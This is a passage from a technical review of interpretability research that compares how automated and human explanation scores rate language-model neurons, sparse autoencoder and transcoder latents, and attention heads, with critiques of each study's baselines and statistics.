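| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

In Llama, the neurons scored about the same as the latents of an untrained SAE. Only a quarter of the top-32 neurons scored 0.62 or higher on fuzzing, while three-quarters of the feed-forward latents scored above 0.69. Gemma's neurons did better, and their scores overlapped with those of the latents. A quarter of the top-32 neurons scored at least 0.70 on fuzzing, while a quarter of the latents in the large SAE scored 0.67 or less.

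Latents usually fire less often than neurons, but that can't fully explain their lead, because they also lead in a pair of rows in the table where the average rates are nearly equal. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so keeping 32 per token gives an average firing rate of 1 in 448 tokens. The smaller Gemma SAE's latents average about 1 in 460 at layer 20, and they lead by 0.11 on both tests.

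The table has no row for raw neurons, so it doesn't show how much sparsifying helped overall. Going from 256 neurons to 32 raised Gemma's scores by only 0.02 to 0.03. (The size of the Llama SAEs is also uncertain, because the paper lists 262,000 latents in one place and 65,000 in another.)

### Scores on factual sentences

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gap between neurons and latents, though on a narrower test. The test ran Gemma 2 2B and 9B on short statements of fact, such as "Somalia is located in Africa". For each unit, GPT-4o-mini read the three statements out of 20 that activated the unit most, then predicted its activation on six others, three with high activations and three chosen at random. As in simulation, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

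Neurons averaged 0.18 in the 2B model and 0.13 in the 9B model. Latents from three places in the network averaged between 0.52 and 0.64. Chen and colleagues also tested principal components of the feed-forward activations, which are directions chosen only because the activations vary most along them. These scored 0.13 and 0.20, about the same as neurons.

Each unit's score is very noisy because it comes from only six statements. Even if the predictions were unrelated to the unit's activations, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 across units. Averaging over many units removes most of this noise, but not the effect of how the researchers chose the units. They took the units most active on the facts, and a single fact activates more neurons than latents, so the chosen neurons include more that respond only weakly.

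Chen and colleagues addressed this by ranking the units by activation and scoring them one at a time. The highest-ranked neurons still scored below 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for the highest-ranked latents. This supports a real difference between neurons and latents, but only for units that respond to one kind of text. The three random statements may also help latents more than neurons, because a latent probably has zero activation on all of them.

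### A nearly equal result

Neurons already split the feed-forward block's output into parts, so Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* whether training a separate network to find parts is worthwhile. They applied SAEBench to five models and gave the most detail on two middle layers, layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

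Ye and colleagues' SAEs decompose the output of the feed-forward block into about 16,000 latents for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. To sparsify the neurons, they kept the ten with the largest absolute activations at each token. They also scored the neurons of a transformer with random weights. The explanation score in the table is SAEBench's version of detection, and explained variance is the share of the variation in the block's output that the units reproduce. They knew of no public transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

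| Units | Explanation score, Gemma | Explanation score, Llama | Explained variance, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 | 70% | 59% |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | – | 64% | – |
| Raw neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 100% | 100% |
| Sparsified neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 16% | 24% |
| Neurons, random transformer | 0.679 | 0.656 | 100% | 100% |

SAE latents score about 0.07 higher than raw neurons in both models, but only 0.01 higher than sparsified neurons. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output direction, so that neurons with a larger effect count for more, changed the scores by no more than 0.004.

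Small differences in score matter here because even an untrained transformer's neurons score 0.679 in Gemma. Above that baseline, the SAE gains 0.103, the sparsified neurons 0.093 and the raw neurons 0.031. The raw neurons thus achieve 30% of the SAE's improvement in Gemma and 59% in Llama, which makes it hard to call them "nearly as interpretable". The sparsified neurons achieve 90% in Gemma and 94% in Llama.

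These percentages are rough because the random transformer provides a baseline only for raw neurons. A fair baseline for the SAE would be another SAE trained on the random transformer, and sparsifying the random neurons might raise their score too.

How to read the scores also depends on how many of the 14 excerpts in each test activate the unit. If four do, as SAEBench describes, a judge that always answers "none" scores 0.71, the same as Gemma's raw neurons. Ye and colleagues describe two activating excerpts, which would raise that judge's score to 0.86, above every average in the table. Four is more likely, since they used SAEBench's code.

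The SAE's remaining lead of 0.01 over sparsified neurons could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues report the SAE's score as 0.782 ± 0.274 and describe the margin as two standard errors. If that were right, the study couldn't detect any of these differences. A margin that wide looks more like the spread between individual units. If so, with SAEBench's usual sample of 1,000 units, each average would have a standard error of about 0.004. The lead over raw neurons would be far too large to be chance, but the lead over sparsified neurons would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

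SAEBench also measures properties other than how easily a judge can explain a unit. Neurons did better on absorption, which happens when a latent for a simple property, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on some words because more specific latents activate instead. The SAE scored 0.087 in Gemma, and neurons scored almost exactly zero (lower is better). SAEs did better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as a person's gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041 for raw neurons), although Ye and colleagues consider that measure unstable.

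### What the sparsified neurons leave out

Sparsified neurons match the SAE's explanation score but reproduce far less of what the layer does. In Gemma, the ten neurons at each token account for 16% of the variance in the block's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Even a perfect understanding of every sparsified neuron would therefore leave most of the output unexplained.

The neurons and latents also differ in sparsity. Ye and colleagues chose SAEs with close to 100 active latents per token, about ten times the number of neurons they kept. The average sparsified neuron in Gemma fires on 1 in 922 tokens, while the average SAE latent fires on about 1 in 160. Latents usually have the advantage of firing rarely, but here the neurons do. Keeping more neurons would explain more of the variance, but it would probably also lower the explanation score, since the table shows that keeping all of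 them reduces it to 0.710.

The paper's description of this trade-off is confusing. Ye and colleagues plotted their scores against $k$, the number of neurons they kept, and they write in the caption that a higher $k$ means higher sparsity. By their definition it means lower sparsity, because keeping more neurons leaves fewer at zero. They conclude from the plot that greater sparsity lowers the explanation score and improves sparse probing, which tests whether a few units can predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment. If the plot's axis shows $k$, both conclusions need to be reversed.

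The main results agree with the reversed reading. Reducing Gemma's active neurons to ten raises the explanation score from 0.710 to 0.772 but lowers the probing score from 0.827 to 0.768, below the random transformer's 0.798. Discarding most neurons makes the rest easier to explain, but apparently removes information a classifier could use.

The benefit of sparsifying also varies between models. Ye and colleagues repeated the test on seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI. Sparsifying raised the explanation score from 0.727 to 0.766 in the smallest model but changed it by less than 0.01 in the other six. Pythia's results might differ because, unlike Gemma and Llama, it doesn't have gated feed-forward blocks, but the study didn't test this.

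### The blind rating

One of the paper's authors also rated 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma, 50 of each kind. The rater saw the units in random order and without labels, each with the ten texts that activated it most. The rater called a unit superficial if it responded to a feature such as a particular word or punctuation, conceptual if it responded to a broader idea such as a topic, and uninterpretable if it showed no clear pattern. The table counts the first two as interpretable, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts.

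| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Interpretable in total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 6 | 8 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 17–42% |
| Sparsified neurons | 9 | 9 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 24–50% |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19–44% |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 40–67% |

SAE latents were interpretable more often than raw neurons by 2 percentage points, with an interval from 16 points in favour of the neurons to 20 in favour of the latents. With so few units, this is weak evidence that the two are equally interpretable. The rater would have needed about 90 units of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 50%.

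Transcoder latents stand out, leading raw neurons by 26 points (interval 7 to 45) and SAE latents by 24. Most of the extra interpretable units are superficial, however, and all four kinds have a similar number of conceptual units. Ye and colleagues emphasise that similarity, but the one clear difference in the totals favours latents from a trained network.

These intervals account only for the random sampling of units. A second rater might have distinguished vague patterns from no pattern differently, and the study has no second rating to check this. The rater found no clear pattern in 35 of the 50 SAE latents, so an automated score of 0.782 is weak evidence that a typical latent has a clear pattern.

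The rating may not have been blind for raw neurons. After studying labelled examples, the annotator tried to guess which kind of unit produced each set of texts. Random guessing among the four kinds would be right 25% of the time.

| True kind | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 86% |
| Sparsified neurons | 28% |
| Transcoder latents | 18% |
| SAE latents | 13% |

The annotator told the researchers that raw neurons tended to have small activations that varied a lot, so they could be recognized from their activation values alone. A rater who knows a unit is a raw neuron may look harder for a pattern or give up sooner.

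The other three kinds were much harder to identify, but their displays still contained clues, such as the size of the activations. In examples from the paper, the highest activation is 2.6 for a sparsified neuron, 18.4 for an SAE latent and 34.0 for a transcoder latent.

### Different units with similar scores

Neurons and transcoder latents could get similar scores because they pick out the same things. To check, Ye and colleagues compared the output direction of each Gemma neuron with those of the latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An annotator found that the two units' examples matched in over 60% of the inspected pairs with similarity above 0.9, and almost never in those below 0.3.

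Only 527 of the layer's 9,216 neurons (5.7%) had a transcoder latent above 0.9, while 41% of neurons and 66% of latents had no counterpart above 0.3. Most of the transcoder's latents were therefore different from the neurons already in the block.

The latents with no close neuron were also easier to interpret than the neurons with no close latent. The annotator found 20 of these latents interpretable, compared with 9 of the 50 neurons (18%). The share for the latents is either 47% or 40%, because the paper's counts for them add up to only 43 but its percentages imply 50. Either figure is more than twice the share for the neurons. The transcoder seems to add interpretable units that no single neuron provides.

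Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The transcoder may have separated meanings that each neuron combines, as its designers intend, or it may have introduced patterns that the original block doesn't use. They couldn't tell which from this experiment. A higher interpretability score wouldn't show which is right either, because both would produce latents that are easy to explain.

### Why the two studies disagree

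On detection, Paulo and colleagues found a gap of 0.26 between feed-forward latents and the top 32 neurons, while Ye and colleagues found a gap of 0.01 with the top ten neurons. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain most of the disagreement, but their designs also differ in several ways.

| | Paulo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models with neuron scores | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and others |
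| Neurons kept per token | 32 or 256 | all or 10 |
| Latents in the Llama SAE | 262,000 | 32,000 |
| Activating examples for scoring | 10 from each tenth of the activation range | mostly strong activations |
| Share of examples that activate the unit | half | about 4 in 14 |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
| Reported average | median | mean |

Three of these differences probably contribute little. In Llama, cutting the number of neurons from 256 to 32 raised fuzzing by 0.01 and left detection unchanged, so going down to ten might not help much either. A larger dictionary helps the latents somewhat. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with eight times as many latents scored 0.04 higher on detection, and the two Llama SAEs differ by about the same factor if the larger one has 262,000 latents. Paulo and colleagues found that the same latents got similar detection scores whether the judge was Claude 3.5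 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B.

The choice of layer is also unlikely to be the cause, because Ye and colleagues used the middle of the model, and latent scores in Gemma 2 9B stayed roughly constant after the first few layers.

The mix of examples explains more. When only four excerpts in 14 activate the unit, a failure to recognise activating text costs less than it does when half of them do. Suppose the entire gap of 0.26 came from such failures. The judge would then have recognised activating examples 52 percentage points more often for latents than for neurons. In SAEBench's mix, the same difference would produce a gap of

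$$\frac{4}{14} \times 0.52 \approx 0.15 .$$

That is much smaller than 0.26 but still far from 0.01. If some of the original gap came from non-activating examples instead, the SAEBench gap would be larger than 0.15.

The most likely remaining cause is the strength of the activating examples. SAEBench uses mostly strong examples, whereas nine-tenths of those that Paulo and colleagues used come from below the top tenth of the activation range. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons match transcoder latents only on top-activating examples.

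The two results are compatible if a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to explain as a latent's and its ordinary activations are much harder to explain. This is an inference, because neither study scored its units by the other's method. If it is correct, it favours latents for most practical purposes, since someone who wants to know what a unit does on an ordinary sentence will usually be looking at an ordinary activation.

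### Neurons trained to be sparse

Sparsifying a finished model removes activations that the model learned to use. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this by training a language model with sparsity imposed from the start. The model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight strongest neurons in each layer can be active at any token, so the average neuron fires on about 1 in 1,024 tokens.

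They scored 100 random neurons with a balanced form of detection. GPT-4o-mini explained each neuron from its top-activating text, then classified ten activating and ten non-activating examples, so guessing would score 0.5. The dense models in the table have no limit on active neurons but are otherwise similar.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
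| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Widening the layers raised the score a little, and limiting the number of active neurons at the same width raised it much more, by about 0.20. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's prediction loss. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected the text for 20 random neurons and found a clear concept for every one, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. This result is consistent with as few as 86% of all the neurons having a clear concept, and the people judging them had built the model.

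The score of 0.866 is higher than any SAE average in Ye and colleagues' main results, but it comes from a different test and a corpus of only short children's stories, which cover fewer subjects than web text and may be easier to explain. Korznikov and colleagues also didn't publish an explanation score for latents in the same model, so we can't tell whether its neurons are more interpretable than an SAE's latents. Their results do suggest that neurons aren't inherently harder to interpret than latents, because training can greatly affect how interpretable neurons are.

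The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of the sparse model to see whether either would recover that layer's neurons. Both had exactly the right number of latents and the right number active per token. For each neuron, the researchers found the latent with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. So even where a layer's neurons are easy to interpret, an SAE can learn quite different units.

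In a final experiment, Korznikov and colleagues reversed the process by training a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer's 8,192. They measured which sparse neurons were active when each dense neuron was. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time, which are unrelated in the text but had to share a neuron because the dense block had too few. In this small model, at least, compressing interpretable neurons into a narrower layer was enough to produce polysemantic ones.

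## Results for attention heads

An attention head has no single number by which to rank sentences, so researchers have mostly examined heads one at a time or scored smaller units taken from them. Close study of individual heads shows how much of a head's behaviour its top-activating examples can reveal.

### What top examples reveal about a head

Anthropic used HeadVis, its browser for attention heads, to study four heads in its language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers read each head's examples without scoring them, then checked their impressions with other methods.

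The researchers already knew one early-layer head from work on how the model tracks line width, where the head attends from each newline to the previous one. Its examples on ordinary text showed two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers read.

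Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the head's three apparent behaviours could have been the same one. To check, the researchers took the token pairs for which the head wrote the longest vectors, collected its query, key and output vectors, and plotted each set along its principal components. Years, words and newlines formed separate clusters in all three plots. This matched the differences seen in the text, and the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although such plots can mislead because the directions in which vectors vary most aren't always the ones that affect attention.

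It is also easy to understand, since a person could describe each of its three behaviours in a few words. But an explainer that wrote only one short description might cover a single behaviour and get a poor score. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, they found a detail that the examples had not shown: the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. An explanation that covered every year up to 1999 would fit the examples but be wrong about 1995.

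A middle-layer head was much harder to interpret. Earlier research had found that it selects the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top-activating examples contained such a question. These questions are rare in ordinary text. The head did something similar in a sentiment-labelling task and in a dialogue between two speakers, where it found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it to the position where the model was about to use it. The examples only vaguely suggested this behaviour, and the head's vectors varied continuously without forming clusters.

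The researchers found the pattern through attribution, which divides an attention score among pairs of latents, one active at each of the two tokens. Each kind of text involved different latents. Latents for different kinds of relevant content point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, which is a reason to treat the head's attention to them as one behaviour. The researchers' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced because they studied only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the others.

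A head with three unrelated behaviours was easier to explain than a head that may have only one. If the explainer could list several behaviours, a test based on explanations would probably rank the polysemantic head as more interpretable.

### A rule that appeared only in constructed sentences

Another middle-layer head attends mostly between place names, with some people and teams. In one example, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is more closely associated with. This suggested that the head connects things that *don't* belong together, so the researchers wrote sentences to test this.

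One attention head was tested on 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and claimed that all were in a certain country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. Choosing one of the five cities at random would give 20%.

The head's weights explain the result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries. The head therefore suppresses attention between members of the same set.

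When the researchers rechecked the top-activating examples, many still didn't fit the rule. Some weren't about places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's activity on ordinary text the rule covers. A detection test would come closer to measuring this, and this head might score poorly on it.

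One example also shows why reading the words may not be enough to interpret a head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". That "a" doesn't suggest a place, but an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

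A fourth head responds to rhyme, which a judge could discover from the text, unlike the Zambian "a", which no judge could discover without tracing the earlier head. In a poem, the fourth head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It is a variant of an induction head, which normally finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token after it. This head matches the vowel sound instead, which lets it find where a rhyming line ended.

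### Earlier attempts to explain heads in bulk

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) explained attention heads automatically by linking each head to a neuron. They found neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large that each promote one particular next token, such as "as" or "number". They ran 10,000 prompts through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most.

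A head's activation on a prompt was the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, which is one version of the projection method. The head counted as active if that value was at least two standard deviations above the average across heads. GPT-4 received the active and inactive prompts, wrote an explanation of the difference, and used that explanation to classify ten new prompts.

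Some explanations were clear. For the "number" neuron, one head was active on rankings ("peaked at number one") and another on identification numbers ("passport number"). However, the average score was only 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Changing the number of prompts for the explainer to 10 or 30 made little difference (0.571 and 0.565).

High scores for individual heads are weak evidence, because each comes from at most ten prompts. If five are active and five inactive, a judge who guesses gets at least eight right about 5% of the time, so some heads in a large sample will score highly by chance.

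The scoring method adds some uncertainty because Neo and colleagues' description of it doesn't match their formula. They describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which would be balanced accuracy. The formula instead averages the share of the judge's "active" answers that are correct and the share of its "inactive" answers that are correct. If seven of the ten prompts are active, a judge that always answers "active" would score 0.5 under the description but 0.7 under the formula, because the study uses the first share alone when the second is undefined. It matters which version they used because the average score is only 0.075 above guessing.

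GPT-4 also had trouble with induction heads, which are active when a phrase repeats. Each prompt repeats a different phrase, so the prompts have no words in common. Its explanations were too broad or pointed to the length of the prompts. Induction heads are among the best understood, so a low score from this method can mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern.

Removing a head reduced the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on the others. The effect was statistically significant but small. This result supports the link between head and neuron, but it applies only to prompts that strongly activate that neuron. The head may do other things on other prompts.

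Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. They trained SAEs on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer, so each latent's decoder direction has a section for each head. The length of that section indicates how much the head contributes to the latent. They used these lengths to choose ten latents for each head, then judged the head by whether those latents were closely related. All ten were closely related in 14 of the 144 heads, and the estimate counts the other 130 as polysemantic.

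An experiment that did not use the SAE confirmed one of these cases. Head 2 in layer 10 both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. On each task, removing it increased the model's loss more than removing any other head in that layer.

The estimate could still be wrong in both directions. A head with ten related latents might have another role that none of them captures. The method might also count a head with a single function as polysemantic because its ten latents are unrelated. The answer-selection head in Claude could be such a case, since it uses different latents in multiple-choice questions, sentiment tasks and dialogue.

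### Units trained to replace heads

Kissane and colleagues judged latents from the same SAEs in the usual way. They inspected 30 random active latents per layer in GPT-2 small and found 80% of them interpretable on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. With only 30 latents, a share of 80% in one layer has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. In one layer of Gemma 2B, a larger model, the share was 66%.

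This 80% is not comparable with the 10% of heads that seemed monosemantic, because a latent only had to show one recognisable pattern, while a head needed ten related latents.

An SAE latent describes what an attention layer wrote, but it has no attention pattern of its own. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained units that do. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads and trains them to reproduce its output. At token $t$, each unit computes

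$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,(x_s \cdot w_v)$$

and adds $z_t w_o$ to the output, where $w_v$ and $w_o$ are fixed learned directions. As with a latent, only the largest activations count: in Pythia-160M, the layer keeps the 64 highest values of $z_t$ at each token and sets the rest to zero. Since $z_t$ is one number per token, researchers can collect top-activating examples without first having to choose what to measure. The terms of the sum also show which earlier tokens the activation came from.

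The table compares these units with the two alternatives in Pythia-160M.

| | Original head | Lorsa unit | Attention-output latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 12 | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| Attention pattern | its own | shared by 64 units | none |
| Output | any of 64 independent directions | one direction | one direction |
| Scored in the study | no | yes | yes |

He et al. scored units with an automated explanation test like the one Bills et al. introduced for neurons. They applied it both to the top-activating examples and to the earlier tokens that contributed to each activation. Each group contained 100 units. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, the Lorsa units scored significantly higher than the sparse-autoencoder latents in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties.

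If there were no real differences, about one of the 24 comparisons would be significant by chance at the 5% level, so nine significant results suggest that some differences are real. They don't clearly favour either method, because a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would happen about half the time if both were equally likely to win. The ties are weak evidence that scores are equal, because a comparison with 100 units per group has only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and would often miss smaller ones.

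He et al. conclude that Lorsa units are about as interpretable as SAE latents. But they didn't test any of Pythia's original heads, of which there are 12 per layer, so the result doesn't show how interpretable those heads are. Lorsa units and SAE latents are both trained to be sparse, and each unit writes in only one direction, so the comparison is closer to one between two kinds of latent.

Lorsa units can also be much narrower than heads. He et al. list separate units for induction on "ve", last names, abbreviations and words after "and" or "with". Anthropic argues that methods with one output direction per unit tend to split a behaviour such as copying into many pieces, when it might be better to treat it as one. Splitting makes each piece easier to describe, but understanding the whole layer means reading more of them.

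The two groups also differ on whether single behaviours spread across several heads. He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of Lorsa units spread this way, and describe a unit for predicting "you" that draws about equally on two heads. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it suspects such spreading happens but has no confirmed example in a real language model. The groups may disagree partly about what counts as confirmation, since a unit trained to imitate a layer can combine two heads even if the model doesn't use them as one part.

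### Scoring the directions inside a head

Two studies from 2026 avoid training new units by dividing up the weights of the original heads. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler parts. For a head's query and key weights, the attention score before the softmax becomes, leaving out a constant factor,

$$z_{ts} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_t \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

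Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the attending token with a direction $v_k$ at the attended token. The singular value $\sigma_k$ determines how much a match between them affects the score.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use these directions to explain why a head attends to a particular token. They split the residual stream into each earlier component's contribution along each direction, then remove these contributions, most important first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend.

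They traced signals on 100 prompts like the sentence about Mary and John at the store. For each signal, a language model read the token pairs that activated it most in a sample of ordinary text and wrote an explanation. A judge then tested the explanation on a mix of top-activating and random contexts.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals scored | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
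| Median accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Median precision | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Median recall | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Counted as interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% |

Recall is much higher than precision in all three models. The judge accepts most of the real examples but also many random ones, so the explanations tend to be too broad. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts its top contexts significantly more often than random ones. Franco and colleagues intend this criterion only to separate signal from noise, so a signal can pass with a mediocre explanation.

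The 13,406 scored signals also probably include many near-repeats from similar prompts, because a prompt's trace in GPT-2 small contains 154 signals on average, so 100 prompts would produce about 15,400. All the scored signals come from one task, and a head's signals in other kinds of text might be easier or harder to explain.

Franco and colleagues compare their scores with a median of 0.76 for SAE latents, which they took from Paulo and colleagues instead of rerunning the test. That figure and its interquartile range match the fuzzing result for Gemma 2 9B's larger SAE. The comparison is therefore between signals from three smaller models and latents from a larger one, with examples chosen differently. It is weak evidence that latents are more interpretable, and it can't reliably show how much more.

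Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When that name comes second in the opening pair, the head receives a signal whose explanation is "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, it receives more general signals about parallel structure. The head's top sentences would show it copying a name in both cases, with no indication that it finds the name differently.

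In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the units even more like latents by treating each singular vector as an SAE encoder direction. A vector's activation is the positive part of its dot product with the residual stream. They took the top three vectors from each side of the weight matrices of all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B, and tested the positive and negative ends of each vector separately. The explainer read the 16 strongest examples from 5 million tokens, and the scoring set contained 8 activating and 20 random examples.

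One head shows both the appeal of this method and the problem with giving a head a single label. In one matched pair of directions, one direction responds to festivals (F1 score 0.96) and the other to holidays and months (1.00). F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting this pair's singular value to zero disrupted that attention. But in another matched pair in the same head, one direction responds to phrases such as "from [place]" (0.85) and the other to abbreviations for places (0.67).

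Many other vectors scored zero, which happens when the judge identifies none of the activating examples. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may encode more abstract functions that explanations based on literal text can't describe. They also caution that high scores don't prove a direction is meaningful, because explainers can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. They therefore also rely on the effect of removing a direction.

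Their chance level may be too low. They give an F1 score of 0.143 for random prediction, but with 8 activating examples out of 28, a judge that accepts everything scores

$$\frac{2 \times 8}{2 \times 8 + 20} \approx 0.44,$$

and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.36. A direction with a score of 0.4 would look well above chance by the published figure, when a judge could get that score without reading the explanation.

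Scoring a query direction separately from its key direction allows the usual single-token test, but that test does not show whether the two directions match. Franco and colleagues rank pairs of tokens instead, which takes the match into account. Neither study scored neurons or latents alongside its own units.

### Reading a head from its weights

All these methods still depend on a corpus. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, remove that dependence with MAPS, which infers what a head does without running the model. They compute

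$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U,$$

where $E$ turns tokens into vectors and $U$ turns vectors into scores for each possible next token. Each row of $M$ shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. If a head maps countries to capitals, the row for "France" should have "Paris" near the top.

The researchers first checked heads for 20 such relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores computed from the weights usually agreed well with the heads' outputs on short prompts. The correlation across heads was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.44 for the location of a work. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that MAPS identified for capitals cut accuracy on capital-city questions from 0.97 to zero, while removing random heads left it at 0.95.

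To find functions they hadn't listed in advance, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose vectors each head lengthened by the largest factor. They gave GPT-4o these tokens, along with the five outputs each token promoted most. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. A human check found that 80% of its judgments about whether a pattern was present were correct, so the true share could be noticeably different.

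MAPS doesn't require a definition of a head's activation, and attention to the first token can't appear in its results as a meaningful pattern. It can also find functions that rarely appear in a corpus. In GPT-2 small, it identified 25 heads, unreported in earlier circuit studies, that copy names or map countries to capitals.

However, MAPS does not use the query and key weights, so it shows what a head would write but not when. It would miss the suppression of cities in their own country, which happens entirely in those weights. It is also limited to relations between single tokens and finds fewer patterns in early layers, so it probably wouldn't reveal that the line-width head attends from one newline to the previous one.

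It found that among heads that implemented at least one of the 20 relations, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B had relations from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge. These shares are far below the estimate that 90% of heads in GPT-2 small have several functions. The higher estimate could still be right, because a list of 20 relations leaves out most of what a head could do, and the models differ.

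### Heads, neurons and latents in one test

None of these seven studies scores a model's original heads, its neurons and an SAE's latents with the same test, so they don't support a ranking of the three. The table shows what each study examined and what it used for comparison.

| Study | Units examined | Comparison under the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | original heads, without scores | none |
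| Neo and colleagues | original heads, each tied to one neuron | none with neurons or latents as units |
| Kissane and colleagues | attention-output latents, and heads by way of those latents | none |
| He and colleagues | Lorsa units | attention-output latents |
| Franco and colleagues | query-key signals | none; the latent score comes from another study |
| Cho and colleagues | singular vectors of heads | none |
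| Elhelo and Geva | original heads, from their weights | none |

Scores from separate papers are a weak substitute for the missing direct comparison of attention heads with neurons and latents. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for latents and 0.62 for the top 32 neurons in Gemma 2 9B, and Franco and colleagues reported 0.60 for signals in Gemma 2 2B. These scores seem to put attention signals about level with sparsified neurons and well below latents. But the neurons and latents were tested on activating examples from their whole range, while the signals were tested only on their top contexts, which are usually easier to recognise. The signals also came from a smaller model and a single task. Even without those differences, the scores would apply only to the signals that reach a head, and a head that receives several clear signals can still be hard to describe as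 a whole.

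## What a high score does and does not establish

Most of the comparisons found latents easier to explain than neurons, but that alone doesn't make latents better units for understanding a model. An interpretability score measures how well a description fits the text on which a unit is active. A unit can score well because words follow simple patterns, whatever the model has learned. It can also score well while having little effect on the model's output.

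### The same test on a random network

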